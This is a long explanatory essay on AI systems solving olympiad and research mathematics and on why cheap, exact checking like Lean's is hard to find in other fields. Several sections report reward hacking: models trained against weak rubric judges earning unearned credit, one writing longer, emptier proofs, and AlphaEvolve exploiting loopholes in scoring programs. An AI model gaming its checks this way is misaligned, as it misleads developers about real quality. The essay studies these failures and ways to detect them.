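The tiles are arranged around a central square like a pinwheel. The same pattern works for any grid whose side is a square number, such as 2025 = 45². It uses 44² = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 × 45, and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller ones where the edge of the grid cuts off the pattern. The total is 2,112 tiles, little more than half the obvious answer.

A contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Listing the column of each uncovered square, row by row from the top, gives the numbers from 1 to 2025 in some order (2, 4, 1, 3 in the small grid). *Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) then uses a theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres, which implies that the lengths of the longest rising selection and the longest falling selection from such a list add up to at least 90. When the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal, the rising selection contains all 2,025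 numbers. The harder part is to show that long selections force extra tiles. lean-tom (2026) posted a complete Lean proof of about 4,700 lines on the Lean community's forum.

*Vibe Reasoning* (2025) reports that only six contestants solved the problem, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro later found both the answer and a proof. The models could run Python code and keep notes in files, and people had designed the prompts. The answer had been public for months by then, so the result shows less than a contest solution would. It also fits verified search well, because a program can find the best tiling for small grids and leave the model to guess the pattern. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 arrangements of uncovered squares, and a 9 × 9 grid has 362,880. Without code, a model has to see the pinwheel or work through the arrangements in words.

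### How far 2026 has overtaken Burnham's argument

If the perfect scores that companies claimed in 2026 hold up, language models can now solve whole olympiad papers, including the hardest problem. That year's Problem 6 (Chen 2026, *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*) defines a sequence in which each new number is the smallest larger one that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier number. It asks for a proof that the gaps between successive numbers eventually repeat. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 6, 8, 10, 12 and so on, but other starting numbers give much less simple sequences. AlphaProof failed in 2024 on a similar problem about a counting sequence, where the solver also had to discover what the sequence settles into. A score doesn't show whether a proof contains an idea or a thousand cases, so Burnham's method was to read the proofs.

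The unit-distance result is better evidence against his argument, because experts had seen no reason to try the approach that worked. That leaves a narrower claim, that models succeed where known tools are enough for someone who keeps trying them in unlikely places. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* takes this view and finds no genuinely new technique in the proof. Thomas Bloom says a human solver would have needed time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith that generalizing his grid would work, and enough number theory to finish. He credits the model with superhuman patience and very wide technical knowledge.

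Others now think even the narrower claim is out of date. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express after the October release that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes". Outside mathematicians have barely begun to read those manuscripts, so it is too early to say whether they contain new theory or hundreds of clever combinations of existing ideas.

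### What mathematicians say of the proofs

Terence Tao's assessment of AI changed quickly. In 2024 he compared working with a chatbot to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). After the 2025 medals, he said in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that they were a real milestone but not a fair comparison with students, because "an AI can think as a crowd", and that the systems struggled with anything outside the literature. By October 2026, he was describing an era of "proof abundance" in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), in which people without special expertise can increasingly get solutions to open problems, though he said most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with massive computing.

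Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto changed his mind about AI mathematics within months. After the 2025 medals, he noted that contestants spend about 90 minutes on a problem while good research takes months or years (reposted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026 he still put the models at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). In May he checked the unit-distance proof for OpenAI and called it the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself. But he said the best AI mathematics comes from "trawling through entire problem lists", whereas a person picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

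Much of the remaining criticism is about understanding. Kevin Buzzard is fairly relaxed about this, telling Live Science (*Proof by intimidation*) that mathematics already has papers with 20 authors that no single person fully understands. Tao is more worried. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he argues that slow human proofs also train researchers and record instructive dead ends, which AI proofs mostly lack. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue.

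Some of these witnesses have ties to the companies. Tsimerman, who called the unit-distance proof "really impressive", announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

### The four senses of insight

The newest models can probably solve contest problems in few trials, if claims such as Cline's gold-medal result for 12 cents are right. On open problems, this varies by problem. Astra never failed on two of the Erdős conjectures and never succeeded on most of the others, and even a single attempt could include many Lean checks.

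The unit-distance proof is the clearest case of a new idea. Its ingredients were in the literature, but nobody had put them together for this purpose, and Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas". However, the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Without the model, nobody had a particular reason to do that. The new idea was partly a decision about where to look, and research depends heavily on such decisions.

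The unit-distance proof contains ideas that help with other problems, unlike AlphaProof's case-by-case proof of the 2024 functions problem. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine, four mathematicians including Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can both grow. People made that connection, not the model. Sawin tried to extend the method to the distinct-distances problem and to unit distances in three dimensions, and met serious obstacles in both. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that the models don't have broader agendas. A mathematician's sense of which other problems an idea might help with usually comes from such an agenda.

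The evidence is weakest that AI systems know whether an answer is right before checking it. OpenAI's 2025 model did recognize that it had no answer to Problem 6. But Wood points out that one published success leaves out all the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong, and Tao warned in Live Science that the answers "will always look convincing", whether right or wrong.

The models also seem to be poor judges of what they can solve. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who found several AI solutions to Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they mentioned that a problem was open, so they learned to make problems seem easier than they were. If the model could reliably estimate its chances, its progress would not depend so much on how a problem was described. Price deals with this by asking a fresh copy of the chatbot to check each solution, and repeating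 the process until he has something that looks workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the result, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who will.

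## What changes when checking is slow, noisy or open to gaming

Barreto can send Price's proofs to a mathematician because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. But experts can find out how long a battery lasts only by building and testing one, however carefully they study its design. The methods that worked in mathematics may therefore fail in other fields, depending on how much they relied on the proof checker.

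Lean suits training and search for six reasons. It practically never accepts an invalid proof, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. A check usually takes seconds and very little compute, and repeating it gives the same verdict. Lean can also check a proof of any statement in its language, so developers can generate unlimited practice problems without an answer key.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (not Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO project) argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make verification easy: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Lean doesn't meet the last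 condition, since a nearly complete proof gets no credit. Developers can get round this by having the model try each problem many times and using its success rate as the score.

Wei believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet those four would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are slow to check or have disputed answers, so they provide little evidence of how well AI does on such tasks.

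People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of program tests. This doesn't help with everything, such as Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

### What breaks without each property

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one accurate simulation of a photonic cavity, a tiny structure that traps light, takes about 10 hours. AlphaProof's shortest searches make 250 passes through the tree, and each pass depends on the results of earlier ones, so at 10 hours per pass a short search would take more than three months. The prose method would slow down less, because all the checks in one round of DeepSeekMath-V2's search can run at the same time. Its 16 rounds would take about a week on roughly 33,000 machines.

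Price would then be the obstacle. At an assumed 4 cents per core-hour, one run of the cavity simulation on 16 processor cores costs $6.40. At that price per check, DeepSeek's largest search, with about 530,000 checks, would cost $3.4 million for one problem. Checking each of AlphaProof's 80 million training statements just once would cost about $500 million, and most of them needed many more checks.

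An inexact checker could corrupt AlphaProof's training. AlphaProof's longest searches propose up to 96,000 tactics. If Lean wrongly accepted one bad tactic in 10,000, up to about ten would enter the search tree. Any that appeared to finish a goal could complete a false proof, and the network would then train on it. The prose method already relies on an inexact judge and compensates by repeating checks and comparing the results.

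AI judges make similar errors outside mathematics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had models mark answers to medical questions against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. They compared the verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. In 10.3% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the majority rejected, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8%.

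AlphaProof's scheduler also depends on repeatable verdicts, because it drops a statement for good once Lean accepts a disproof. A laboratory can rarely settle a question with one measurement. If the random error in a single measurement is five times as large as the difference between two designs, it takes about 200 measurements of each design for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Random error at least averages out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer as

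score = true quality + *B* + *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise and *B* is the judge's bias, such as a liking for long answers. Reward hacking happens when training raises *B* while the true quality stays the same or falls. For Lean, both error terms are practically zero. MiniMax's M2, which learned to write longer and emptier proofs, had found a way to raise *B*.

The supply of problems may be the hardest property to replace. AlphaProof could practise on millions of variants of one target because Lean could check its proofs without being given the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had 12,519 medical questions for training, each with its own rubric. In a laboratory, a new variant may need new materials and a new measurement method, so test-time reinforcement learning on variants would usually be infeasible.

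### AlphaEvolve: search with an automatic score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how far the method stretches when the check is still automatic but measures quality instead of proving a theorem. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a simple starting program and a scoring function.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them, with their scores, to a Gemini model.
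3. The model proposes a change to the code.
4. The scoring function runs the new program, and the result goes into a database for later rounds.

New programs can start with small tests and move on to harder ones only if they do well, so bad ideas use little computing time.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and the previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

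AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a small language model, and its checks had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov and colleagues say this makes it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each evaluation. So better proposals made slower checks practical, as the formula (*g* + *v*)/*p* predicts.

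The comparison somewhat favors AlphaEvolve, because its trials can be much bigger. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had it write programs that search for a construction. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and may test millions of candidates in what counts as one trial by the language model.

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. They concluded that it is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Hints helped a lot. On a problem about sets of points in a finite geometry, AlphaEvolve at first found only weak constructions. When they told it how small a set was possible,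 without saying how to build one, it improved immediately and eventually matched the known result.

AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in scoring programs. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it only at certain points, a search can find a function that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw this kind of "cheating phenomenon". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), about how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got a high score by returning a type of value the scoring function did not expect. Users can repair the scoring function and start again, which is affordable when a run costs a few dollars.

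AlphaEvolve is now a product, but customers must still provide the evaluation metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. Novikov and colleagues consider tasks that need manual experiments outside its scope.

### The cost of a check in different fields

Machine learning lies between these extremes. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote and ran small training jobs. Each round took 40 to 60 minutes, including the agent's work, and 15 rounds used 20 to 30 hours of computing time on one type of Nvidia graphics chip. The table compares this with the other fields.

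| Field | What one check takes | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Seconds in Lean at olympiad length | Hardly ever, if the formal statement is right |
| Prose proof marked by a model | 4,000 to 8,000 tokens | About 24% of accepted proofs were wrong in one test of a trained judge |
| Medical answer marked by a model | One or more model calls | 4.8% to 10.3% of verdicts gave too much credit (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
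| Program tests | Little time, once someone has written good tests (Wei) | The tests miss faults they don't cover |
| Algorithm search with a score | 0.7 milliseconds and 0.62 seconds for two AlphaEvolve results (Liu and colleagues) | Loopholes in the scoring program |
| Physical simulation | About 10 hours for a photonic cavity, 11 to 27 hours for a large computer network (Liu and colleagues) | The simulation leaves out something that matters |
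| Small training run | 40 to 60 minutes and 1.3 to 2 chip-hours per round (*Evolving Ensemble of Agents*) | Results vary by chance from run to run |
| Laboratory experiment | About 4 days to test one battery cell for 100 cycles (Liu and colleagues) | Cells differ, and 100 cycles may not predict a cell's full life |

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, provides actual figures for the formula. In packing 26 circles into a square, it beat AlphaEvolve's result with two sets of models. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, needed about 900 calls at a total cost of $6, while Gemini 2.5 models needed about 400 calls at a total cost of $35.

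If each call counts as one trial, *p* is 1/900 for Qwen and 1/400 for Gemini, and *g* is 0.7 cents for Qwen and 8.8 cents for Gemini. This is a crude estimate because each program builds on earlier ones. Checking a packing costs almost nothing, so Qwen is cheaper overall even though its guesses succeed less often.

Suppose the same two success rates held for designing a photonic cavity, where each check costs $6.40. Gemini's expected cost would be 400 × $6.49, or about $2,600. Qwen, the weaker guesser, would cost more than twice as much, at 900 × $6.41, or about $5,800. Gemini becomes the cheaper choice once a check costs more than about 6 cents, which is far less than most checks in science cost.

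Slow tests add to the problem. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyzes 121 runs of such systems and reports that a typical run of 100 steps produces about 100 programs. Running 100 battery tests one after another would take more than a year. A laboratory with 100 test stations could finish them in four days, but the model would then have to propose all 100 designs before seeing any results.

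Extra thought between checks can help, but it adds model costs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes agents that analyze results and run their own experiments before they submit a program for formal evaluation. On both test problems, they got the best quality for a given number of formal evaluations, with model costs averaging no more than $4.50 per run. At equal cost, though, whether they beat a version without the analysis depended on the problem. The count of formal evaluations also leaves out the agents' own experiments, so part of the apparent reduction in trials comes from trials that weren't counted.

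### Cheaper stand-ins for an expensive check

A researcher who can run only a few real tests can train a model to predict test results and use its predictions to guide the search. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail, using published measurements of green fluorescent protein, which glows under blue light. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein and searched for brighter ones. As the search moved away from the training examples, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

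Their own system, Janus, keeps revising the predictor. A language model writes several small prediction programs from its knowledge of the field, and Janus then uses real test results to set their parameters and choose which programs to keep. The predictions only determine which designs get a real test first. A design must pass a real test before Janus can base later designs on it.

Across five design tasks, Janus needed on average 59.1% fewer real evaluations to reach 99% of the improvement achieved by a version without predictors, so each real evaluation replaced roughly 2.4. This reduction is substantial but far smaller than the difference between a check that takes a second and one that takes four days. The battery task also appears to have used PyBaMM, a battery simulator, instead of physical cells.

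One of the smaller experiments comes closer to insight replacing trials. The task was to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts to lose too much of it. Every method learned from the same 12 simulations and was then tested on eight unfamiliar network settings. The language model's formula missed the threshold by an average of half a step on the list of computer counts tested, while the best standard statistical method missed by about two steps. The model could draw on general knowledge about networks, such as the fact that losses jump once traffic exceeds capacity. That knowledge came from many earlier experiments by other people, and it would help less in a field where nobody knows the mechanism.

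### Rubrics in medicine and science

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) names complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as fields that often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators. Since 2025, researchers have tried using rubrics to train models in some of these fields.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from a reference answer. Each criterion had a weight, for example 1.0 if essential and 0.3 if optional. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then practised on the questions while GPT-4o-mini marked its answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria from doctors, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 scores. On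 GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

The GPQA gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final test, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Part of the gain depended on the reference answers. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with the plain 1-to-10 judge scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers reached 32.0%, and rubrics written from them reached 35.9%. About two-thirds of the gain from rubrics therefore came without reference answers. The last third required someone who already knew a good answer, and nobody does for an open research question.

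To test rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, later trained the same small model twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but three stronger models all rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

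The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake, at about a third of cases, was crediting a criterion that asked for two things when the answer gave only one. Because the judges share these errors, adding a second judge would remove fewer of them than it would if their errors were independent.

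Even a strong judge could enforce only what the rubric contained. In a test by Mahmoud and colleagues, reported in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for mentioning something. The trained model's answers mentioned more but became less concise and less accurate. The model could earn some of the safety points by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

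Developers can at least detect this kind of gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. If the training judge is only generous, the gap between the two scores stays constant, so a widening gap is a warning sign of gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of when the scores given by the stronger models peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

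There is also a good argument that learned judges will become good enough. Written proofs once seemed a poor fit for reinforcement learning because no program could check them. But a few months after MathArena found public models' proofs full of errors, DeepSeek had trained a judge well enough to build a prover that solved five of the six IMO problems. In medicine, replacing a weak judge with a strong one removed most of the exploitation, and judges will presumably keep improving. Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining the two rewards beat using either alone.

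How useful a trained judge is depends on where the evidence for an answer is. DeepSeek could train its judge on reliable marks because a mathematician can tell whether a contest proof is right by reading it. A medical rubric contains what doctors already know, so a judge can check an answer against it. But if nobody has tested a drug, a judge can check only whether the case for it is consistent with known facts. Its verdict is then a prediction, like the protein predictor's, and the judge needs real results to stay accurate.

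### Does skill from mathematics carry over?

Another approach is to train a system in mathematics and use it where answers are hard to check. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) uses "math for AI" to describe the hope that practice at mathematics might build reasoning skills useful everywhere.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at a wide range of tasks outside mathematics. The result held across model families and sizes. It is encouraging for this field because AlphaProof and the later prose systems all relied on reinforcement learning.

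But the other tasks included science questions, coding, planning, logical deduction and following instructions. For all of these, someone already knows the answer or can judge a reply quickly. The results show that skill can transfer between fields with quick checks, but they don't show that it improves guesses about an experiment nobody has run.

The evidence from the mathematics systems is mixed too. OpenAI's 2025 IMO model and its unit-distance model were both general-purpose, which suggests that broad training can carry over into mathematics. But strong general models were much worse at suggesting points for geometry proofs than a small model trained on proofs from the engine it worked with. Skill carried over poorly even within mathematics when the model had to know what a particular engine could do. Laboratory work may require similar knowledge of a particular lab's equipment and materials.

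A more direct test would be to give extra mathematics training to one of two copies of a model, then ask both to predict the results of experiments that finished after their training data ended. This would require no new experiments, because laboratories would already have the results.

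## Machine learning research: would better reasoning mean fewer experiments?

Several groups have recently asked models to predict machine learning experiments that nobody had yet run, or to choose which ones to run on a fixed amount of compute. Their results test an argument that leads from olympiad medals to cheaper AI research:

1. AI systems reach mathematical truths with few outside tests.
2. The ability behind this is general.
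3. Theory and past data are enough to work out how a change to a neural network will turn out.
4. A capable enough system therefore needs fewer training runs.

Mathematics supports the opening claim only in part, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven record on the Erdős conjectures showed.

There is less evidence that the ability is general. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, set AI agents 40 tasks from ten sciences. Each task came from a published paper that was hidden from the agents. The agents received the question, the raw data and related literature, and had to produce the analysis and a report. Experts wrote the marking criteria, on which 50 points means evidence as strong as the original paper's. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. The agents' failures mostly involved method and evidence, such as following the wrong experimental protocol or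 missing the scientific core of the question.

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest language model in that test, is no longer a leading model, so newer ones would probably score higher. But AI systems had already won olympiad gold in 2025, which suggests that skill at contest proofs does not bring equal skill at analysing data.

### Predicting a result before the run

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's predictions with those of human experts. It took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from the papers' results tables. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method came out after the model's training data ended.

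OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better of two methods about half the time. After Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers, it was right 77% of the time.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%), a gap small enough to be partly luck. When Wen and colleagues counted only the researcher who had done best on each topic, the human score rose to 60%.

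The model's gain came from training on outcomes alone, not from reasoning, so it probably learned from thousands of past experiments which kinds of method tend to win. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, it was right only 48% of the time. They suspect that the written reasoning was too poor to learn from, and a stronger model might do better.

By October 2026 the best models could make useful predictions of experiment results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight small machine learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed changes to a working solution, then implemented and ran them. Half the changes had to aim for a better score and half for a worse one, so that the results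 would include both. Five models then saw each proposed change with its code and predicted the new score.

Across 269 ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and Kimi K3, the weakest model, did so 69% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also report *R*², the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, which would be 1 for a perfect forecaster. It was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. More reasoning helped the stronger models. Opus 5.5's *R*² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

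Some results contradicted the models' predictions. In the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameter values, a change intended to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose by about as much as a typical change moves it on that task.

Forecasts of this quality can still save runs. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves, on average, a fraction √*R*² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5 that fraction is 70%. If a lab has ten ideas and can run only one, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would gain slightly more than the best of four picked at random. With a hundred ideas, its top-ranked idea would gain about as much as the best of 15 picked at random.

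Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of one standard deviation, the real change averages about 0.8, so a lab that relied on its forecasts would find them slightly too large. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes, because Opus 5.5 predicted an average change of only 1.2 standard deviations when the real change was two. But a forecaster who is unsure should hedge in this way.

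The study has no human baseline. It tested each idea only once, for at most 15 minutes, so chance affected some of the measured changes. None of the tasks involved training a large language model.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested predictions about longer experiments, which models and people had proposed while working on AI research tasks. For each of 1,173 experiments, a model read the description and the earlier results from the same project, then predicted the score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next.

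On this scale, a forecaster who always repeats the last score has an average error of 0.61. No amount of reasoning could bring the error below 0.21, because training involves chance. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

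*MLE-World* (2026) describes a way to skip runs by forecasting their results. A trained language model reads a program and predicts what it would print, including whether it would crash and with which error. If the model is confident enough, the search uses the forecast instead of running the program. Agreement between the predicted and real output was 62.8%, so the method depends on the model being less confident when its forecasts are wrong.

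### Choosing experiments on a fixed amount of compute

Jaffe and Sherburn's main experiment measures how much compute good judgement saves. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models from scratch and making models resist hostile prompts.

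The comparison group was 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same compute, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If the best human used 20 chip-hours to reach a score and a model used 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. A model can get a high multiplier by picking better ideas or by testing them in smaller runs, so the multiplier reflects both *p* and the compute per check in the report's formula.

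Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Opus 5.5's lead in final scores was much smaller. It got 14% further than the best human, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution.

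Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and the best humans about 49. An experiment can contain several training runs, so Opus 5.5 may not have run half as many trials. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 often bundled runs together, while people usually changed one thing at a time. The number of runs is also a poor measure of judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 write and run its own code, it made about three times as many training runs as when it directed the coding agent, but its multiplier was almost the same (0.80 against 0.84).

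The models seem to have gained mostly by choosing well among known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the literature. Most followed a published recipe or combined several, and none contained a wholly new component. None of the best human solutions did either. The strongest human attempts had the advantage of measuring early how much scores varied by chance and then ignoring any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation.

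Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking saves compute. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In another version, the model had to write 200,000 tokens between experiments before it could idle, unless the running experiment ended first. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. On six of the tasks, this version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

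The extra thinking raised the total cost of an attempt by 53%, or roughly $140 based on the costs that Jaffe and Sherburn report. It saved about $28 of compute, since 40 hours on the chip cost only $100. On a job that used a thousand such chips, the same proportional saving would be worth about $28,000, so extra thinking would easily pay for itself if it worked as well there.

That is a large assumption, because these tasks are much easier to check than the work of a leading AI company. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score is reliable. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the human results used for comparison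 came from people who had seen the scores.

TasteVal also provides some evidence that the ability is general. The multiplier closely tracks Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that judgement about experiments may be improving without AI companies training for it directly. But general ability as the index measures it can't be the whole explanation, because the relationship changed abruptly in December 2025. Before then the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6.

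### Faster training code and open-ended questions

Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This figure compares the finished code with the original and doesn't count how many versions the model timed. Timing a small program takes little compute and gives a clear result, so a model can try many versions. Better guesses and many trials probably both contributed, but the speedup alone doesn't show how much each did.

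Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same unevenness in the companies' own reports on recent models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but they often failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. Progress would then come in spurts, because the parts that AI can't improve would eventually hold back the rest.

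*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents had no score to improve. The researchers gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the agents' work.

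The agents could write code and run experiments, so they probably lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's attempts at their own question. Still, these agents got almost nowhere when they had to decide what would count as an answer, whereas the agents in TasteVal had a reliable score and matched or beat experts.

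### A theory that saved tuning runs

People have already used theory to run fewer experiments in machine learning. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, so developers had to tune large models at great expense or guess.

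In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published a solution. In simplified form, their reasoning starts with one unit in a network, which adds up signals from *n* other units. Adam, a common training method, moves each of the unit's *n* weights by roughly the learning rate at each step. These moves tend to push the output in the same direction, so it shifts by about *n* times the learning rate.

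Suppose tuning shows that a learning rate of 0.01 is best when *n* is 100, and that this shifts the output by about 1 per step. When *n* is 10,000, the same learning rate would shift the output by about 100, and training would probably fail. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the shift back to about 1. Yang and colleagues worked out how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with the network's width so that the best settings for a small model stay close to the best for a wide one.

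Researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as large. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. All the tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

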